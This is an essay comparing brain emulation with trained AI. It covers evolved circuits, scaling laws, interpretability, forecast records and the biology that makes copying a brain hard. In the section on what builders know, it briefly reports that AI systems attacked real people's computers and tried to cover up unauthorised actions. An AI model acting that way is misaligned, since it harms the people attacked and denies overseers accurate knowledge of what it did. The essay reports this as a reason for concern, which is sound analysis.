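One of Hanson's readers then brought up an experiment that tests the principle directly. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit. He used a square of 100 cells on a chip that a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 without a clock or any other timing component, although each cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, far less than the length of one cycle of either tone.

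Thompson's computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones and scored how well the output voltage distinguished them. It then bred the next 50 strings, mostly by recombining and mutating the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson tested which cells affected the circuit's performance by fixing their outputs at constant values. By his count the circuit used only 32 cells. Some of the cells he could not fix without harming performance had no connected path to the output. They must have influenced the others by some route outside the normal wiring, perhaps through the power supply or an electromagnetic effect between neighbours. A copy made from the wiring diagram, with only the cells that had a path to the output, would have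 lacked these cells and worked badly.

The circuit also depended on its location on the chip and its temperature. When Thompson loaded the best string into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

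Selection for signal processing therefore does not by itself guarantee decoupling. Hanson had allowed for useful coupling only as a source of randomness, but Thompson's circuit used specific physical details of one patch of silicon. The temperature results suggest that selection makes a system independent only of whatever varied while it was evolving. Evolution can exploit anything that stayed constant. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* makes the same point about other evolved circuits, which can use steady features of their surroundings that no experimenter specified.

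By this rule, brains should be better decoupled than Thompson's circuit. His strings evolved on one patch of one chip, whereas every animal grows a new brain, and no two brains match molecule for molecule. A genome that produced a working brain only when certain molecules were in exactly the right places would soon die out. Thompson planned to evolve circuits under similarly varied conditions, on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping they would work on any chip of that type. But some things are much the same in every healthy brain, such as the chemicals that diffuse between cells and the electric fields around them. We have no reason to expect selection to have made brains independent of these, so an emulation may have to include them.

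There is a more general argument that living things need some level at which they are independent of fine detail. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, point out that an organism has to control itself and its surroundings in order to survive, and that it can do this cheaply only through large-scale quantities. Heating a glass of water is easy, but changing the motion of one chosen molecule in it is almost impossible. They also give decoupling an exact form. Let X be the complete physical state of a system and Z a coarser description of it, such as which neurons are firing. Z is self-contained if

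P(future of Z | past of X) = P(future of Z | past of Z)

so that somebody who knows the history of Z gains nothing, when predicting what Z will do next, from knowing the rest of X. *Emergence* (2025) calls this informational closure, and reports that it is equivalent to being able to control the system at the coarser level without knowing anything about the finer one.

The equation makes Hanson's claim partly testable. Researchers cannot record a brain's complete physical state, but they can check whether adding a detail, such as the concentration of some chemical, improves their predictions of when neurons fire. If it does, firing alone is not a self-contained level, and the model has to include the chemical or a proxy for it. The argument about control makes it likely that brains have at least an approximately self-contained level, but that level may be too complex to scan and compute.

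Learning raises a further difficulty for copying a particular person. Even if the human genome builds brains that don't depend on accidents of their material, each brain then spends decades adjusting to its own material. It may come to rely on quirks of its cells, much as Thompson's circuit relied on its patch of silicon. *Mortal Computation* (2023) takes this idea furthest, with the thesis that processing in a living system is inseparable from its physical material, so what the system has learned is lost when the material fails. Thompson's results were less discouraging. When he moved the whole final population to the new part of the chip, another of its 50 circuits came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. A frozen emulation couldn't relearn in this way, but one with good update rules might, and so recover from the loss of its original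 cells.

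## The case for building AI directly

Many people who expected to design AI from principles thought its main advantage over copying a brain was that they would understand it. Developers have since built very capable AI by training it instead. Supporters of direct building can now point to working systems, but they have lost part of their original argument.

### The argument from design

People who know why a machine works can choose what it will do and check the design before they build it. A bridge engineer, for instance, can calculate in advance the load at which a beam will break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI), applied the same reasoning to minds in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He described the design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent.

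In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the future of AI in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Hanson's summary near the end, Yudkowsky wanted a set of good values and an architecture clean enough in theory that people could come close to proving what the AI's values would be once it was powerful. Yudkowsky did not think testing was enough, because an AI's behaviour while it is weak may reveal little about its behaviour when it is strong.

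In a chapter called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky criticised people who hoped to make a mind without understanding intelligence. He listed five ways they proposed to do it: buy a computer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it, wait for the internet to become complex enough, type in a vast number of common-sense facts, duplicate a brain part by part, or repeat natural selection inside a computer.

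He had two objections. The first was that such projects would probably fail. He said it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need the concept of lift. He made an exception for copying a brain and for simulated evolution, which he expected to work given enough time and resources. The second objection was that even a successful project would be dangerous, because its builders could not predict that the result would be good. He agreed with Sandberg and Bostrom that emulation was possible, but thought it a poor substitute for understanding.

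Engineers also rarely copy nature part by part, since a natural design has limits the engineer doesn't need. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky noted that neurons operate at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that evolution built the retina backwards. He saw no reason to think the brain's ways of reasoning were any closer to the best possible. An emulation on fast hardware might escape the slowness of neurons, but it would still reason the way the brain does. The brain's complexity is also weak evidence that intelligence has to be complex, because evolution tends to produce intricate designs even when simple ones would work.

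Hanson, who expected intelligence to be mostly a matter of details, asked how often powerful insights occur and how many of them AI would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, but he thought even that would be far too little for a single project to overtake the rest of the world. He had seen mostly variations on a few old ideas in the AI research he had looked at. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions.

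### Trained instead of designed

The first of Yudkowsky's five proposals, a powerful computer running neural networks, came closest to what happened. Nobody had to discover a theory of intelligence first. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the chapter on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called buybuydandavis objected that machine learning already routinely produced algorithms that outperformed other methods even though people did not understand them.

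The history of flight also supports the commenter. The Montgolfier brothers, who sent up the first hot-air balloons to carry people in 1783, believed that smoke lifted the balloons. Their theory was wrong, but they had seen cloth rise over a fire and could keep trying different balloons. Developers training a network can similarly try a change, measure the result and keep what works.

In *Failure By Analogy*, another of his posts, Yudkowsky argued that neural networks' resemblance to the brain was a poor reason to expect them to succeed. He did not say they were bound to fail, and his argument may be right even though they succeeded. But he clearly thought, wrongly, that an AI project without insight had little hope.

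Hanson was wrong in a different way. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought an AI needed a great deal of content, and praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. But he also commented that AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows. Training on text does this without anyone entering the facts one at a time. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) estimates that developers train a modern language model on about ten trillion words, whereas a person encounters about a hundred million.

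Yudkowsky's second objection has held up much better. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeated his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei added that people outside the field are often, and rightly, alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own systems work. The argument from design therefore supports a kind of AI that hardly anyone is making. Developers of trained AI try to choose its goals through post-training, but they cannot check those goals against a design.

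### What the builders know

Amodei compares training an AI to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the watering and the trellis, which determines roughly where the plant will grow, but not its exact shape. AI developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the network then develops mechanisms that they did not choose.

They can also measure, and partly predict, how well a model has learned to predict text. A token is a word or a piece of one. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, the model's average error over N tokens is

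L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers found that this error falls smoothly as they use more computing, data and larger networks. A common way to write the relation for computing, C, is

L = L₀ + A / C^α

where L₀ is the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing removes about 11 per cent of the second term. Ganguli credits these scaling laws with motivating much of the investment in computing and data. They let a company estimate what a larger model would gain in accuracy before paying for it.

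In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of this error for its own models, on text it had kept out of their training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason in steps, and that models below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token from about 37 to 45 per cent. Nobody would guess from those percentages that the model with the lower score could do research mathematics, and Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

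The models' mathematical ability appeared rather suddenly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions, one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

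Error can fall unevenly over time even when it falls smoothly with more computing, because budgets and methods change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI's help with the work.

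Builders know even less about which motives a model will have. The error L measures how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same L could behave very differently once they can act. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Tests of behaviour catch some of this, but they give less assurance than Yudkowsky wanted from a design.

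### Understanding a model after training it

Developers might still recover some of the advantages of design by examining a model after training it. They have much better access to a trained network than neuroscientists have to a brain. They can read every weight, and they can run the same input twice, changing one part of the network the second time to see what happens. Amodei describes a circuit that Anthropic traced in one of its models. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing Dallas sets off activity representing Texas, which together with the idea of a capital leads to Austin. Anthropic had also identified over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion.

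In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are much less tangled than most researchers had believed. He says people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary check of one language model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but denies that it solves interpretability. Jonas and Kording could examine every transistor of the Atari processor without learning how it worked as a whole. Similarly, a list of what each neuron does is only a start on explaining why a model lied to a user.

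Two of the largest interpretability teams have scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from fully reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. A year later Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One of his reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading what models write. The claim that builders don't understand trained AI is less true than it was in 2019, but nobody can yet work out a model's goals from its weights with confidence.

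### The record of forecasts

If emulation is the route whose steps are known, its supporters should have predicted its progress better. The best-known dated promise came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, who said in a 2009 lecture that a computer simulation of a human brain would be built within ten years. He and IBM had begun the Blue Brain project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer, and in 2015 the project published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The European Union also funded the Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's plans and ran from 2013 to 2023 at a cost of around 600 million euros. After hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction in 2014, the project changed its leadership and moved towards building shared tools and databases. It ended without a simulation of a whole human brain that behaved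 like one.

Researchers also disputed what had been achieved. IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced simulations of a mouse brain in 2007 and a cat brain in 2009. Markram wrote to IBM that the cat simulation was a scam. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, points out that Markram's complaint cast doubt on his own work too. Anyone can run a huge number of equations and say they resemble a brain, and Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success either. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones would have provided one, but these projects were far from meeting it.

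But Markram's missed date is only limited evidence against their plan, because he did not follow it. Nobody had a connectome of any mammal's cortex, so Blue Brain connected its model neurons largely by chance wherever their branches came close together. Seung notes in an extract in Scientific American that researchers had already found exceptions to this rule. Most other forecasts for human emulation are not due yet, so the record on this route consists mainly of one conspicuous failure. Sandberg's 2014 model gave emulation very little chance of arriving before 2040, and Schons expects it by the late 2040s.

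AI forecasts are easier to assess because the dates of so many have passed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

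| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009: computer simulation of a human brain | By 2019 | Not achieved by December 2026 |
| AI researchers' median, December 2024: AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
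| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The second row surveys more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences, and their forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd did little better on the same question, giving AI a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027.

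Not all the forecasts were too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he reckons that events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Accuracy also depends on which forecasters are considered. In August 2025, Todd was predicting a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than Epoch AI's median respondent had predicted for the end of 2025.

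The two records are also hard to compare directly. Most of Todd's examples are predictions of test scores or revenue a year or two ahead, while Markram was predicting a finished product a decade away. Ten-year forecasts are harder for either approach. The researchers' prediction of 2054 is a fairer comparison with Markram's, and it missed by more, though in the opposite direction.

### Whether the understood route is the predictable one

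The AI record doesn't refute the claim that emulation is the more predictable project. Supporters of that claim said AI depended on insights that could come at any time, so an early arrival is no more surprising than a late one. Someone who called AI unpredictable in 2008 and then saw a thousand specialists miss a date by decades could feel vindicated. The record fits Hanson's version less well, because he expected AI to advance through a great many small steps, and that progress should have been slow and steady.

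But the record does weaken the link between understanding and prediction. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from repeating cycles, without any theory of gravity. Similarly, people who followed measured trends in AI predicted its progress fairly well without understanding the systems. Todd says his early forecasts were too low largely because he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and set many of them halfway between the old trend and the new one. His forecasts improved once he corrected this. But following a trend doesn't help predict when it will change, as the break in OpenAI's figures in February 2026 illustrates. Trends in test scores are also little help in predicting what goals a system will have.

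For emulation, the main defence is money. Suppose the work will cost W dollars in total and people spend b dollars on it each year. It will then take

T = W / b

years. Knowing the steps may help someone estimate W, but b depends on governments and investors. Take W as $30 billion, in line with Schons's estimate of tens of billions for the first human emulation. At $60 million a year, roughly what the Human Brain Project spent on all its activities, the work would take 500 years. At $3 billion a year it would take ten. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so the second budget is small by the standards of AI. Nobody who said that the steps of emulation were known had promised that anyone would pay for them, and Sandberg allowed for this when he made the year in which serious work begins a random quantity in his model.

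But if supporters can blame every delay on a small budget, no delay will ever count against them. The calculation also assumes that more money buys proportionately faster progress, which is doubtful for modelling neurons, the step Sandberg and Bostrom themselves thought money would help least. And emulation is short of money partly because an unfinished human emulation has few obvious buyers. AI companies could sell each model while they worked on the next, and the scaling laws gave investors a reason to pay for a larger one.

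A small brain is a better test of the claim, because a lack of computing power can't explain a failure to simulate it. The worm's connectome dates from 1986, and a model of its 302 neurons needs little computing. Yet Seung wrote, in an extract reprinted by Scientific American, that nobody had yet come close to simulating the worm's whole nervous system. Researchers lacked good models of its neurons.

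## Whether a brain can be copied without understanding it

Better models of neurons would help anyone trying to simulate a worm or a person, but they may not be enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that a team would also have to work out what the neurons accomplish together. "Uploading" means emulating a particular person.

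### Two programmes with the same first step

Byrnes describes two approaches, both starting with a human connectome and as much other data as the scan can provide. In the cell-by-cell approach, which Hanson favours, a team models each kind of neuron and then simulates all the neurons together. The resulting software would be a list of billions of entries, each giving one neuron's properties and connections.

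In the reverse-engineering programme, the team uses the map to work out the brain's algorithms. It then measures anything the scan missed and writes the algorithms as software that a programmer can read, with variables for quantities such as prediction error. The rest comes from the scan, as huge tables of numbers that hold one person's memories, beliefs and desires. Nobody could read these tables, so even this team would understand more about how the brain learns than about what it has learned.

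Supporters of emulation say that it needs no theory of intelligence, but only the cell-by-cell programme keeps that advantage. Byrnes doesn't oppose emulation, and for safety reasons he would prefer a copy that nobody understood, but he doubts that anyone can make one. He thinks the connectome is the slow and expensive part, and wants people to produce a connectome whichever programme they favour.

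### The milk reflex

His most detailed example is the neurons that make a mother's milk flow. A suckling rat gets milk only every five minutes or so. About 9,000 neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, make the hormone oxytocin. Most of the time, each fires one to three times a second, out of step with the others. Then they all fire together, each 50 to 150 times within about three seconds, which sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood and releases the milk.

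Physiologists recorded these bursts in the 1970s but took decades to explain how the cells synchronised, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. The cells release oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that in the standard account only receive signals. Dendrites from several cells lie in bundles, so oxytocin from one cell excites its neighbours, which then release more. The cells also produce endocannabinoids, chemicals that weaken the signals reaching them from elsewhere.

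Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, put these facts into a model of 48 neurons and 12 bundles, using some 30 years of data. Each neuron has dendrites in two bundles and works as a leaky store of charge, but its firing threshold T moves:

T = T₀ + S − X

Here T₀ is the resting threshold, S is a rise caused by the cell's own recent firing, and X is a drop caused by oxytocin in its two bundles. Suckling gradually makes the oxytocin in the dendrites available for release. When enough is available, a few quick spikes in one cell can lower the thresholds of its neighbours, which then fire faster and release more oxytocin, and the burst spreads from bundle to bundle. Each burst uses up some of the store, which takes minutes to refill. The model's bursts came about every four minutes and closely matched those of real rats.

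A map of synapses would not have revealed how these cells communicate. Studying them outside the animal would also have been misleading, because the cells burst out of step in slices of brain tissue, and their bursts were too long and too weak in cultures of the whole hypothalamus. Rossoni and colleagues had to tune their model until it matched recordings from living rats. Byrnes stresses that the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce, and that these neurons are unusually easy to reach. Someone who wanted only the function could instead have written a program that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

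But the example also supports the other side. Once physiologists knew which signals mattered, fairly simple equations could reproduce the bursts, including effects that seem paradoxical. *Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network* (2012) describes how an injection of GABA, a chemical that normally quietens neurons, can trigger bursts in a suckled rat. In the model, quieter cells use up less of their oxytocin between bursts. Working upwards from the parts succeeded here, although it was slow and the researchers needed a known result to aim at.

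The model is also incomplete. *Beyond lactation* (Maier, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bursts become stronger, longer and more clustered as lactation goes on. Rossoni's team fixed the model's parameters after tuning them, so the model has no rule for this change.

### Slow chemistry and strange connections

An animal that feels sick hours after eating a new food may avoid that food later. Byrnes cites research that traced this aversion to neurons in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. A new taste starts two chemical processes in these cells within 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight, so the cells are presumably still in an altered state when the sickness begins. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds might test two such cells identically, get different results and not know why.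 An emulation could do without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes help in ordinary thinking, for instance by making an idea easier to recall a few hours after its last use.

He points to the synaptic triad in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The triad joins three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its signal out through a dendrite. A team can deal with one odd connection by studying it and adding it to the model. But there may be many more, and a team with a standard model of the synapse might not notice that some connections don't fit it.

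Other examples concern chemistry inside cells. Some receptors open a channel for charged atoms, which is easy to model. Others start a chain of reactions that can change almost anything about the cell over almost any period, including which genes are active and how its synapses learn. A team working cell by cell would have to trace these chains in every type of neuron that has them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, matter too. Some glia in the brain's internal clock have daily rhythms of gene activity that affect when an animal moves.

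The oxytocin receptor is one of those that start chains of reactions. Maier and colleagues describe one such chain whose response to a dose x rises very steeply, roughly as

response = xⁿ / (1 + xⁿ)

with n between 4 and 5. If n is 4.5, doubling the dose from 0.7 to 1.4 raises the response from 17 to 82 per cent of its maximum. They do not know whether the chain works this way in the brain. If it does, a model with a moderate error in the amount of oxytocin could put a cell in quite the wrong state.

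Byrnes accepts the conventional view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, and thinks that scientists who place memory in the cell nucleus go much too far. But he doubts that changes in the nucleus are small enough to leave out of a simulation. Understanding what these changes do would let a team judge what it would lose by ignoring them. Without that understanding, the team would have a simulation that didn't match the data and wouldn't know what was missing.

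### Thirty neurons in a lobster

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Biologists have its connectome but still cannot fully explain how it works, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes but warns he has not checked. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and its composition changes over time. *Why is there no successful brain simulation (yet)?* (Stiefel 2019) uses this ganglion to illustrate how little data modellers have for setting the parameters of a large simulation.

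A made-up example shows why the variation matters. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is

R = k · w · s

where s is the incoming signal, w is the strength of the synapse and k is how excitable the cell is. The stomach works properly when k · w is 6. One lobster has k = 6 and w = 1, and another has k = 1 and w = 6. Both digest their food. A modeller who averages the two animals gets 3.5 for each number and a product of 12.25, about twice what it should be. Recordings of the firing rate reveal only the product, so they cannot tell the two lobsters apart. But if learning adds 1 to w, the product becomes 12 in one animal and 7 in the other. A model that fits today's recordings perfectly may therefore go wrong as soon as its synapses change.

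The same history describes a dispute, now more than half a century old, between two explanations of how cells in the eye detect motion. Even a connectome of the relevant cells in the fly, published in 2017, did not settle it. This is weaker evidence against copying than the lobster example, because a team with accurate models of the cells could reproduce the circuit without knowing what it computes. In the lobster's case, the team would lack the numbers it needs to run a model at all.

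### Counting parts and functions

The cell-by-cell programme looks easier if the brain combines a few kinds of parts into a great many different circuits. People who favour the programme tend to assume that there are far fewer kinds of low-level part to study than functional components to work out. Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are about equal, because the low-level parts are so varied. He also thinks the number of functional components is at most in the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these have to build the rest of the body as well as specify the brain's algorithms.

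However, the same genes also specify the kinds of cell, so if the argument limits M it limits N too. Nor is the limit tight, since 20 genes that can each be on or off allow more than a million combinations. The amount of work also depends on how hard each item is. If c is the average effort to characterise a part and d the average effort to work out a function, the programmes require

N · c and M · d

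If N and M are both 1,000, and a part takes one researcher two years while a function takes ten, the cell-by-cell programme still needs only a fifth of the researcher time that reverse engineering does. Nobody has good estimates of these two times, c and d. Byrnes says he finds questions about function more tractable than most people seem to, but admits he may be deluded. His count weakens the assumption that there are few parts, but it doesn't show that reverse engineering would be quicker.

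### Why learning is harder to copy than reacting

Brains change over periods from thousandths of a second to decades. Models cover the fast end much better than the slow end.

| Process | Typical time | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to signals and fires | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations, but few measured values for individual cells |
| A synapse weakens or strengthens with rapid use, then recovers | Up to a few seconds | Simple models fit recordings well |
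| A synapse changes its strength for hours or days | Minutes to hours | Rules that fit particular experiments |
| Synapses and branches grow or disappear | Minutes to weeks | Researchers cannot yet track the changes reliably |

The best-known rule for lasting change depends on timing. If a signal arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, the synapse gets stronger, and if it arrives shortly afterwards, the synapse gets weaker. In its simplest form, the gain in strength for a signal that arrives a time t before the neuron fires is

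gain = A · e^(−t/τ)

where A is the largest possible gain and τ is a few tens of milliseconds. With τ at 20 milliseconds, a signal 10 milliseconds early produces 61 per cent of the largest gain, and one 100 milliseconds early less than 1 per cent. For a taste and a sickness three hours apart, the rule gives practically nothing, so a brain that relied on it alone could not learn to avoid the food. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the simple version also fails to capture how the change depends on the frequency of firing or on bursts. More elaborate rules consider several spikes together or model the calcium that enters the cell.

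Scientists struggle to find better rules because they can't watch enough synapses for long enough. An electron microscope shows a synapse in detail, but only in dead, sliced tissue, so it can't show the same synapse before and after an animal learns something. Researchers could teach many animals the same thing and kill them at different times, but this would yield only averages, which would not change if half the synapses grew by 20 per cent and the other half shrank by 20 per cent. Researchers can use light microscopes to image the same synapses repeatedly in a living mouse for weeks, but only near the brain's surface and in much less detail. An electrode on a single cell measures its currents very precisely, but usually only for minutes or hours before the cell deteriorates.

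Mistakes in update rules can also accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 1 per cent each day, and nothing corrects it. After a year the synapse will be about 38 times as strong as it should be. A ten-second test would not reveal the fault. Real brains have ways of keeping synapses within bounds, and a model would need these as well.

### Two defences of the cell-by-cell programme

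Hanson replies that cell models are enough. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he writes that a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the whole brain with proportionally more resources. He also expects the cell models to be manageable, because he expects signals to be decoupled from the rest of a cell's physics. Byrnes's examples don't contradict the first claim, since even the oxytocin neurons are cells that send signals, though by an unexpected route. The examples count against Hanson's further suggestion that most of the brain's signals are spikes, which are easy to identify.

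Hanson also expects people to understand in great detail how brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most". That is a safe prediction, but it doesn't help determine whether emulation is a more predictable project than AI.

A researcher known as davidad was much more optimistic and presented a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion on LessWrong, he explained why a team could leave out most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so each neuron must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across a synapse but not much further, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so everything that matters for thinking happens at membranes and synapses.

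Even on this argument, a map of shapes and connections would not be enough. The team would also have to measure the amounts of many proteins in each part of a neuron's membrane, because these proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones. To develop the method, davidad proposed using organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recorded activity. The discussion's host pointed out that an organoid doesn't do anything, so the test can't show whether a function has survived. With a worm, researchers could check whether the model retained the animal's memory of where to find food.

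The argument from reaction times applies only to quick reactions. Several readers objected that difficult thinking takes minutes or days and may depend on changes in synapses. In reply, davidad, who was defending a plan for a frozen emulation, said that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

The host suggested that such a copy might still be useful. He guessed that if a team scanned a gifted student on the way into a mathematics olympiad, the copy would do about as well in the exam as the student. Byrnes had no firm opinion about the exam, but said the student had acquired most of the skill during months of practice. A frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of physics but could not build on its own new results. It would be worse off than H.M., a patient who could not form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953,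 because H.M. still improved at manual tasks with practice.

### Learning a copy from recordings

A team could also try to copy a brain without modelling its cells. A commenter under Byrnes's post proposed training a neural network to behave like a particular brain. Researchers would fill a mouse's laboratory home with cameras and sensors, build a virtual version of it, and train a network to control a virtual mouse until it moved as the real one did. They would then train another network to predict the first one's weights from a brain scan. The commenter said that this did not strictly require any neuroscience, although knowing some would make the training more efficient.

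Zanichelli and colleagues would call the result a simulation, because it would not reproduce the brain's inner workings. In the LessWrong discussion, the host asked about training a large network to predict recorded brain activity. Davidad thought this somewhat better than training it to imitate words, because activity is closer to the underlying process. But he and Lisa Thiergart, another participant, worried that the network might learn a different way to produce the same outputs, and then behave quite differently from the brain in situations outside its training data.

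The amount of data is a problem too. Suppose a woman's speech and movements reveal 50 bits of information a second. Recording her nonstop for a year would yield about 1.6 billion bits, but her brain has more than 100 trillion synapses. At that rate it would take over 60,000 years to collect one bit for each. Recordings of other people could fill in only what she has in common with them. Brain recordings hold far more information, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis according to which highly predictive models of even the worm would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. They think it will probably never be possible to record a whole human brain cell by cell.

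Their own plan combines the two approaches. Researchers would record and scan the same small animals, train a model to infer how neurons behave from their structure and proteins, and apply it to larger brains that nobody can record in full. In the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, which suggests that this can work for some properties. This doesn't show that a scan could also reveal how the synapse will change.

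### How much people understand at each step

The evidence so far favours a position between Hanson's and Byrnes's. The researchers who modelled the milk reflex did not need to know in advance how the circuit worked, but they did need to know what it did, in enough detail to see when a model was wrong. A team copying a whole brain cell by cell could manage without a theory of intelligence, but besides knowledge of isolated cells it would need similarly detailed knowledge of what circuits throughout the brain do.

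Scanning is the best-understood step, and its remaining problems are mostly scale and cost. Chemistry is the exception, because electron microscopes show very little about which proteins a synapse contains, and nobody has settled which ones a scan must record.

Researchers partly understand neurons' fast responses. Detailed equations for how a neuron fires date from 1952, and modellers have refined them since, but they haven't yet agreed on how much detail a model needs or measured the equations' parameters for most cells. Most models also leave out slower chemical signals, such as those between oxytocin cells.

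Nobody has a complete set of update rules for any brain. The existing rules describe how synapses behave in particular laboratory experiments, and may not hold in an animal living normally. Finding the rules is therefore the step most likely to need a discovery that disrupts forecasts of emulation.

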